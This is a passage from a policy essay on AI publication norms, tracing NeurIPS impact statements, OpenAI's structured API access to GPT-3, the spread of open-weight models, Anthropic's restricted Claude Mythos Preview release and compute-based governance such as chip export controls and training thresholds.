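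*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about the requirement. Most of those who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three-quarters believed that it had not affected the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The sample was small and self-selected, but their belief was reasonable. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) reported that ordinary reviewers would assess only a paper's technical contribution, and that a separate group would examine any paper they flagged for ethical concerns.

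Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes the NeurIPS organisers' account, in which 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 papers, about one in every 700 submissions. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The post also raises the objection that if such reviewers had more power, a conference might go from rejecting unethical methods to rejecting conclusions it disliked.

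The timing of review further limited what reviewers could do. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the rule with the ethics boards that approve experiments on people. Those boards see a proposal before the work starts, when researchers can still change the plan, but conference reviewers see a finished project. NeurIPS also let authors put their papers online before review, so a rejected paper might already be public.

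The requirement lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. On the new checklist, authors stated whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society and answered questions about limitations, data and code. They could answer "no" without risking rejection. Any discussion of harm now counted toward the page limit, which NeurIPS raised from eight pages to nine, so it competed with technical material for space. Ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it, although the conference's chairs could reject papers in extreme cases.

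Ashurst and colleagues thought one year, with little guidance, was too short to show what impact statements could achieve. They noted that even among theory papers, three-quarters had attempted one. But the rule gave authors almost no reason to do more than the minimum, and the checklist did little to change that.

### Leading developers stop describing their models

OpenAI still went through a conference in 2020, when it submitted the GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS and won one of the Best Paper awards. In 2023 it published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* itself. Beyond a brief outline, the report gives no details of the model's design or size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

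With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld far more than researchers had accepted in 2019. It had withheld the trained GPT-2 model for a time but explained how the model worked. It sold access to GPT-4 while withholding the model and most of the explanation. Most of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed thought that even detailed descriptions of methods should almost always be public, though they did not think that developers must always share a trained model.

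Outsiders had to guess GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) uses OpenAI's published performance curve to estimate that the model had about 17 trillion parameters if its design was conventional, or about 1.1 trillion if it used only part of its network for each token.

OpenAI did not say whether competition or safety mattered more, but the details it withheld suggest competition. A fraudster gains almost nothing from learning how engineers assembled GPT-4's training data, because fraudsters cannot afford to train such a model. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, these details are most useful to groups that can almost build the model already, and in 2023 most of these were rival companies. A hostile government might also have benefited, so the safety reason had some merit.

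The assumption that developers want to publish therefore no longer held for the most capable models. A conference has little to offer a company that earns its money from a model and loses some of its lead by explaining it. The recommendations about discussion and early review could still work inside such a company, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it followed them. Shevlane and Dafoe had pointed out that openness lets the public see some of what laboratories are working on, which it needs to hold them to account. OpenAI offered a partial substitute in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, promising to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

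The people who proposed the rules foresaw part of this. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that misuse could become an excuse for secrecy. By 2021, Partnership on AI acknowledged that it is hard to tell a company's legitimate safety concerns from its wish to protect valuable technology, and that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. It still focused on publication and left product launches to later work. OpenAI had already turned GPT-3 into a product by then, which makes that choice harder to defend than it would have been in 2019.

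### Where the rules still apply

Most AI researchers do not build the most capable models, and many still need to publish at conferences. NeurIPS (2025) still used the checklist but did not require a separate section on broader impacts. The conference's 2026 handbook includes a code of ethics that covers the effects of research on society and the environment, and NeurIPS bases parts of the checklist on that code. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, took most of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS version. It requires authors to discuss their work's limitations and possible effects on society.

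Even if authors predict harms badly, these forms make them record limitations, data sources and methods that later readers may need. Ethics review also grew, and by 2021 NeurIPS had a working procedure for cases it had once handled without one. That year, its reviewers flagged 52 papers for potentially harmful applications and 51 for privacy or security problems. The previous year's figure of 13 papers is not a fair comparison, because it covered only work that had already earned strong technical reviews.

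Reviewing research before release also suits companies that publish little, since they can stop a project early. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document about the model's risks and the company's precautions. The card resembles an impact statement, except that the company decides what goes into it and no conference has to approve it.

The original premise remains strongest in biology. A paper that explains how to make a virus more dangerous can give a skilled reader much of what they need, and its authors usually want to publish it. If AI helps researchers find such a method, publishing it carries the same risk, even though AI companies have become more secretive. The United States has an expert panel for these cases, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, set up after the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001. Its record is mixed. It once recommended removing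 parts of some research on H5N1 bird flu, then reversed its advice after the authors revised their manuscript, so nobody learned whether they would have complied with the first recommendation. Partnership on AI nevertheless urged AI researchers to consider creating a similar body, preferably before a disaster occurred.

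## From withholding papers to controlling access

Expert panels and conference reviewers can ask authors to cut part of a paper, but they have no control over a model that its developer never publishes. In June 2020, almost a year before the Partnership on AI issued its recommendations about papers, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved customers send it text over the internet. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin described this as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

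### How GPT-3's interface worked

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), a fixed procedure by which one program sends requests to another. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI, whose computers ran GPT-3 on it and returned the continuation, so the customer never had a copy of the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement. Sales would help pay for its research, and small companies could not afford to run so large a model themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse, whereas a published model stays available even if it causes harm.

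Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. Before launching its own general-purpose chatbot in November 2022, OpenAI discouraged developers from building them, because an application that passed any request straight to GPT-3 would have made the other controls pointless. Its guidance suggested that a chatbot restricted to mathematics would be acceptable.

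OpenAI also monitored what customers did after approval. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read, so OpenAI built programs to sort the text. One looked for political writing, in case customers were generating election propaganda. OpenAI's policy was to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

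OpenAI changed its rules as evidence came in. AI Dungeon, an online adventure game, used GPT-3 to continue its players' stories. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were writing sexual stories about children. OpenAI had detected this through its monitoring and asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had anticipated problems with political content but was somewhat surprised by this case.

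Monitoring could miss deception that wasn't visible in the generated text. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted roughly one GPT-3 self-help article a day as if a person had written it, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped by choice. Nothing in the articles would have alerted a monitor, because the deception depended on where he posted them and what he didn't tell his readers.

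### A barrier and a gate

Shevlane described the arrangement as a two-part strategy, though he did not claim that OpenAI had planned it that way. The high cost of training keeps free copies from appearing, so people who want the model have to go through its developer. The interface then lets the developer separate harmful uses from harmless ones. The strategy needs both parts, because people who break the rules can switch to an equivalent model if anyone can download one, and the high cost of training protects only the developer's income if it sells access without rules.

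*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the general approach its name. Structured access lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it. It needs one set of controls on who may use the model and for what, and another on modification and reproduction, to stop people from getting around the first set by retraining the model or building their own. For example, OpenAI limited how much each customer could use GPT-3 and by default showed only the five most likely next tokens, probably because a competitor could train a copy on large amounts of more detailed output.

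GPT-2's staged release was not structured access by this definition. The smaller versions were worse at almost everything, not only at writing fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could retrain it. Microsoft had the same problem with its chatbot DialoGPT. Its researchers worried that it would say offensive things, so they published the model without the code that produces its replies. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything.

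An interface also makes a release reversible. OpenAI could offer the largest GPT-3 immediately and forbid a particular use later, whereas it could not take back any version of GPT-2 after releasing it.

The cost barrier lasted longer than some people at OpenAI had expected. Cameron, the senior staff member who had described GPT-2's release as partly symbolic, called the barrier "tiny" and thought it might last a year at best. Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, now wanted to publish an equivalent of GPT-3 because he thought researchers had to understand such models before more dangerous ones arrived. He helped lead EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers. Google's free computing time had been enough for GPT-2 but was far too little for a model the size of GPT-3. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, then offered its processors, but a worldwide chip shortage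 delayed their delivery. In February 2022, EleutherAI published a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

Leahy's motive points to a drawback of structured access. Researchers can see what a model writes through an interface, but to learn how it works they have to examine its internals. Shevlane suggested they could send their analysis program to the developer, which would run it and return the results. That would protect the model, but it would let the developer decide which research on its own product could go ahead.

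### How long GPT-3 stayed out of reach

Ben Cottier measured the delay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* contains his case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He spent about 500 hours on the project in 2022, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, roughly half of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicted text in the same way as GPT-3, had taken at least 10²³ FLOP to train and was about as capable or better. Seven of the nine models met this definition.

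GPT-3 was published in May 2020. Within 7 months, DeepMind had finished a better model, Gopher, which it did not announce for another year. Outsiders could not download an equivalent of GPT-3 until 23 months after its publication, when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. OPT-175B was a deliberate replication of GPT-3 and scored about 2 per cent worse on average across 14 tests. Researchers still had to apply for it, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get it.

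GPT-2's head start over public copies had lasted only four to seven months. DeepMind matched GPT-3 about as quickly as students and universities had matched GPT-2, so the cost of training did little to slow OpenAI's strongest competitor. The other 16 months of delay came from competitors not releasing their models. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every known GPT-3-like model of those two years involved an AI company with more than $10 million. Such companies had commercial reasons not to give a model away, and two of them, Cohere and AI21 Labs, sold access to theirs under rules very similar to OpenAI's. In the staged-release formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, the expense reduced n, the number of groups able to publish, and commercial interest reduced p, the chance that each would.

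The cost barrier was already falling. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a sevenfold fall in 23 months. The cost therefore halved about every eight months, the rate Clark later calculated for GPT-2. The two rates may match by chance, since Cottier's range for GPT-3's cost, $5 million to $33 million, would put the halving time anywhere from about five months to fifteen.

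Cottier ranked publicity first among the factors that helped other developers, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. OpenAI's researchers had tried to avoid publicity. Cottier estimated that they held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, and Cameron told Shevlane that they had deliberately made it "a really big, dull paper". Then OpenAI launched the interface as a product. Early customers posted examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code, and internet searches for its name peaked in late July, nearly two months after the paper came out. The interface helped OpenAI control GPT-3, but the publicity it brought encouraged other companies to build similar models.

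Google and DeepMind already had the money, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, they had lacked only the knowledge of how useful it would be and how reliably scaling improved such models. OpenAI withheld the model but published that knowledge. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier research on scaling, another developer would have needed about 6 months to make the same discovery, with a range of 1 to 18. He also estimated that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months. He thought both delays had slowed imitation significantly but did not calculate by how much.

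Cottier warned that his estimates often span a factor of ten and come from a handful of similar models. The two dates are much more certain than his explanations for them. But the explanations matter more for the publication rules of 2021, because they imply that a paper published without code or a model can account for most of an ability's spread among the companies best placed to use it.

### How the barrier weakened

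An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Running a model costs far less than training it. By the summer of 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, a model similar to GPT-3. Cottier calculated that someone running their own copy could generate 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing, while the same quantity from GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface cost about $4,000. A spammer with a competent engineer could therefore save money and avoid OpenAI's monitoring. However, BLOOM and OPT-175B were no better than GPT-3, and in November 2022 Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better.

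In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave copies of the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version, which was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, beat GPT-3 on most tests. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Shevlane had warned a year earlier that people who receive a model can pass it on and that its developer can never take it back.

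In July 2023 Meta openly published Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. At first such models were well behind the best commercial ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averaged four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of each period counted as 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published V3, which scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chinese companies have since released many of the strongest open-weight models.

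Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days each major open-weight model came out after a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of many tests. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it appeared in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had been released by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

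| Closed model | Downloadable equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Replications by students and universities | 4–7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 (approved researchers) | 23 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little, and other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026; its earlier analysis had found three. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make open-weight models look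 closer than they are. Yet Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another general index when it launched in October, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Shevlane's premise that high costs delay copies has held, but the delay has shrunk from two years to a few months. GPT-3's long head start depended on every capable company choosing not to publish. If one well-funded company publishes its best model as a matter of policy, p is 1 for that company, the chance that nobody publishes is zero, and the delay lasts only as long as that company needs to catch up. All these figures exclude models that developers keep to themselves.

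### Claude Mythos Preview

One such model revived the argument about GPT-2. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that since GPT-3, companies had generally tested their models, added safeguards and then released them commercially. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the decision a departure from how developers had previously released their leading closed models.

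| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Fluent samples, and later a test of whether readers believed them | Thousands of serious software flaws, some with working attacks |
| Purpose of the delay | Discuss the risks and practise caution | Repair the flaws before attackers find them |
| Early access | Four university groups, to study the model | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations, to use it |
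| Wider release | The full model, after nine months | A related model with safeguards, after nine weeks |

The evidence was much stronger than in 2019 and less open to dispute, since an attack on a computer can be tested, whereas readers could disagree about whether a GPT-2 article was convincing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

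Most of these results came from Anthropic, which had something to gain from them. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz around it. He still thought the caution was justified in this case, and people with no stake in Anthropic had seen the same trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had suddenly changed from obvious rubbish to real findings. Anthropic also published details of flaws that developers had already fixed, so other specialists could check them.

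The delay also had a more concrete purpose, which was to allow time to fix software flaws. As Shevlane and Dafoe had pointed out, an update can fix a flaw in a program but not a social habit, so a few months of delay could achieve more with Mythos Preview than with GPT-2. Anthropic's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which together maintain much of the software the world uses. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The partners used the model through an interface without receiving a copy, so this was structured access in Shevlane's sense.

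Anthropic widened access in stages. On 9 June it released two more models, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site that summarises the company's announcements. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passed high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the original invitation-only arrangement with a three-tier programme, in which qualifying security professionals apply for the level of access that suits their work and face fewer automatic blocks. OpenAI had similarly opened GPT-3's interface to more customers over time.

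It is harder to say how soon rivals caught up. Willison noted in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws, and he wanted OpenAI to join the effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, outscored Claude Fable 5 on the general index that Raschka used, but a general score is weak evidence of skill at hacking. A report of 29 October, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, gives more direct evidence. It found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published repairs for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that some of the danger had spread to models that no developer can monitor, though not that GLM 5.3 equalled Mythos Preview, because working backwards from a repair is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

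Critics of the GPT-2 decision doubted that a language model could be too dangerous to publish, and for several years events seemed to support them. By April 2026 there was good evidence that OpenAI had been right in principle but that GPT-2 was too weak a model to prove it, so the verdict on that premise is "reversed". The engineer Chip Huyen came close to predicting this in 2019. She thought staged release had achieved little for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

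### Time for defenders, power for developers

The main argument for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is that it gives defenders a head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted it on those grounds, and Anthropic itself expected similar abilities to spread before long to developers who might not handle them safely. For any single flaw, the head start is long enough only if

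time to find + time to repair + time to install < time until attackers have an equivalent model

Suppose attackers can download an equivalent model after four months. If a browser maker takes one month to find a flaw and another to repair it, and its users install the update within two weeks, they have the fix six weeks before attackers can download the model. A hospital that updates its scanners every two years stays exposed, however quickly the browser maker works.

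AI speeds up the first of these steps much more than the others. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reported spending hours a day on security reports written with AI. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it could describe only some of the flaws it had found, because many still had no fix. The GLM 5.3 result suggests a further difficulty. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker with a capable model can work out the flaw from the fix. For such software, getting fixes to users sooner may protect them better than restricting the model for another month.

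The main objection to structured access is that it concentrates power among developers, who may judge badly, favour their own commercial interests or answer to nobody. Project Glasswing partly supports this objection. Anthropic chose the partners, all 11 outside launch partners are based in the United States, and most are very large companies. They could inspect their own products with a tool that smaller competitors and most foreign governments did not have, and they would become paying customers once the free credits ran out.

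Shevlane had answered a general form of this objection in 2022. He pointed out that publishing a model lets everyone use it without giving anyone a say in how others use it. He also doubted that wider availability makes power more equal. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly benefit the police, because the law lets them make arrests. Likewise, an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. He proposed putting the developer's decisions under outside rules, as governments do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children.

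These replies are a good case against treating open release as the cure. The handcuffs argument applies well to surveillance but less well to finding software flaws, where a small company or a volunteer project with the right model could protect itself almost as well as a large one. The replies also don't justify leaving the choice to a company, since Shevlane's remedy depends on rules that somebody else has to write and enforce. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, combining public and private organisations, might eventually be the best place for such work, but under the October programme security professionals still applied to Anthropic.

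## Computing power as a point of control

A shortage of computing power helped keep copies of GPT-3 scarce for two years. Some researchers had already seen in 2018 that governments might use the same bottleneck. Most reports on AI mentioned chips only as a cause of recent progress. In March of that year, Hwang (2018) asked in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* who designed chips, who made them and where, and concluded that hardware offered governments "one tangible point of control". A month later, Clark told Congress that AI ran on standard hardware and seemed to escape traditional controls.

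Hwang expected computing power to become more important because programs would increasingly learn in simulations or by playing against themselves, which replaces real-world data with computation. Computing power did become more important, but at first because language models needed more of both computation and real-world data. Since 2024, developers have trained models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, which is closer to what Hwang expected.

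### Why chips suit regulation

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, but two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, credit Hwang as one of the first to see what follows from this, and list four properties that make chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or people:

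- Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. By contrast, the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict a published encryption algorithm, RSA.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
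- Concentration: very few companies make them.

Hwang reported that Nvidia had 72.8 per cent of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, in late 2017. Nvidia owned no factories and relied largely on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which had 59 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips. A new factory could cost $20 billion. By the time Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for GPUs in data centres, and TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, could build. The two sets of figures cover slightly different markets, but in both periods a few governments could regulate the industry.

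Language models gave regulators another reason to look at training. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, so a government would struggle to find every copy. Training takes far more chips and happens before there is anything to copy. Training has also become harder to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, 75 times that of the 20,000-chip cluster.

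A government that can see a data centre would still need reports from its owners to learn what the computers are doing, and those reports could expose customers' private data and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues therefore advise leaving small-scale computing alone.

### How fast training compute grew

Two months after Hwang's paper, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez showed how quickly developers' use of computing power was rising. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), they estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. Where possible they counted the operations in a system's design, and otherwise they worked from the hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, trained for five or six days on two GPUs. They assumed that it used a third of the chips' theoretical speed:

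2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Counting the operations directly gave a result within 10% of the estimate based on chips and training time. An inspector who knows a developer's chips and training time can therefore check how much computing the developer reports using.

Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI's page now gives as 3.4. If compute doubles every d months, then in m months it grows by a factor of

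2^(m/d)

A doubling time of 3.5 months means growth of about 11-fold a year. An 18-month doubling time, the usual version of Moore's law, would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the whole period.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called this rate "astoundingly fast", and judging by OpenAI's figures, it could not last. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If a $5 million run had grown tenfold each year only because developers bought more chips, its hardware would have cost $1 trillion after a little over five years. Better chips would only have postponed that point. OpenAI took the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, but Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If recent progress had required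 a 300,000-fold increase in compute, for instance, one might expect progress to slow when companies could no longer afford such increases.

The training compute of language models at first grew even faster than the trend. *GPT-4 Predictions* puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Estimates for GPT-2 are rougher, but 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP is reasonable. On these figures, compute rose about 124-fold in the 15 months between the two models, compared with the roughly 20-fold rise the trend implied. Even if GPT-2 used 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the increase was 78-fold.

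That jump reflects growth in language models more than in AI as a whole. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's calculation that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017. Had the trend held, compute would have grown more than 400-fold over those 31 months. OpenAI had brought language models up to a scale that game-playing programs had already reached.

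Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, compared with the 15 that Amodei and Hernandez had used, and found slower growth in computing power. They also separated the few very large models from the rest, but were not confident that the two groups differed.

| Estimate | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4–3.5 months | 11 times |
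| Lyzhov | Largest runs, 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems, 2010–2022 | about 6 months | 4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models, 2015–2022 | about 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models, 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

Extending OpenAI's trend of 11-fold annual growth for six years from GPT-3 would have overestimated the compute of the leading models by a factor of more than 100, because actual growth was 5-fold. The verdict on the growth rate is "overtaken", but the broader claim that leading developers would keep using far more compute held. The exact rate did not matter for policies that assumed only a handful of companies could afford the largest runs.

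### Export controls on chips

Hwang had named export controls as a likely tool, and the United States already reviewed exports of very fast computers to some countries. On 7 October 2022 it went much further, prohibiting the sale of the most useful AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricting the equipment and software China would need to make such chips itself. It revised the rules a year later. Their main purpose was to hold back a rival, especially its armed forces, and they did nothing to make American developers more careful.

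There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. In late 2024 Clark's newsletter, Import AI, quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. Liang estimated that even the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's leaders for the same result: twice as much because their models and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because the models learned less from the same data.

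Chinese companies nevertheless released many of the strongest open-weight models of the next two years, only months behind the best closed ones. The controls may have failed, or they may have kept the gap from closing completely. The shortage may also have pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. Hwang had warned in 2018 that dependence on scarce hardware would encourage people to look for methods that needed less of it.

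Sastry and colleagues describe other side effects. China stockpiled equipment, restricted exports of raw materials for chips, and produced a more advanced chip for Huawei's phones than many had expected. Critics concluded that the controls were speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips, and others replied that those efforts had begun long before 2022. The original rules also did not stop Chinese companies from using cloud services to rent chips they could not buy.

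The US has relaxed parts of the policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip the rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The government could still have refused these sales, so the premise that chips are controllable held. But the controls depend on political will, which the early research on hardware could not predict.

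### Thresholds for training compute

Governments also began to use compute to decide which models needed scrutiny. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about any model they were training with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since these might be dangerous at a much smaller size. Companies also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at a third of its theoretical speed, would take about 35 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

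No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ training operations when the order appeared. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and since August 2025 it has imposed extra duties on developers of such models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, most of them released by mid-2025, that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was among them, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With compute growing fivefold a year, the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds equals about 17 months of growth.

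Developers now publish so little that Epoch AI could not confidently place another 22 models above or below the European threshold. When it has to infer compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders face this problem, but a government with the power to demand records can avoid it.

A threshold is attractive mainly because a developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, while nobody can test the model's abilities until at least part of the training is finished. Sastry and colleagues regard compute as only a rough guide to those abilities and expect better measurements to allow more precise rules. Used as a rough guide, a threshold picks out the models that deserve testing and spares small developers the expense. It works less well as a measure of danger, and several technical changes have made it less reliable for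 that purpose.

### Cheaper, copied and scattered training

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. In 2022, DeepMind showed that most large models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same compute. If such improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that required 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later and fall below the European threshold a year after that. Chips also improve. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on them has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023.

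Defenders of thresholds reply that the richest developers use the same improvements in their largest runs, so new abilities should still appear there first. A threshold would then warn the government while an ability was still rare. This is a sound defence of reporting rules, but it does little to support using a compute limit to permanently stop an ability from spreading. A limit lowered each year to keep up with these improvements would eventually cover ordinary businesses and universities.

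Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model gains some of the strong one's ability without repeating most of its training, so it can do more than you would expect from its own training compute. Somebody still has to train the strong model, and that run may be large enough to report. If the strong model is available only through an interface, its owner can also look for customers who collect answers in bulk, which is impossible with an open-weight model.

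Decentralised training could be harder to detect. Developers normally put all their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on computers in several countries. Import AI reported that the chips would have achieved 43 per cent of their theoretical speed without communication between sites. The figure fell to 41.4 per cent with sites across the United States and to 36.2 per cent with sites around the world, so even worldwide distribution reduced computing efficiency by only about a sixth.

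Clark pointed out that a government can fairly easily find out who is renting 5,000 GPUs, but would have much more trouble tracking everyone with 100. Companies subject to export controls could also pool their chips. The American order would have missed these pooled chips because it counted only clusters in a single data centre. Its requirement to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, however, did not depend on where the chips were.

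INTELLECT-1 was a long way from that limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and the model had 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

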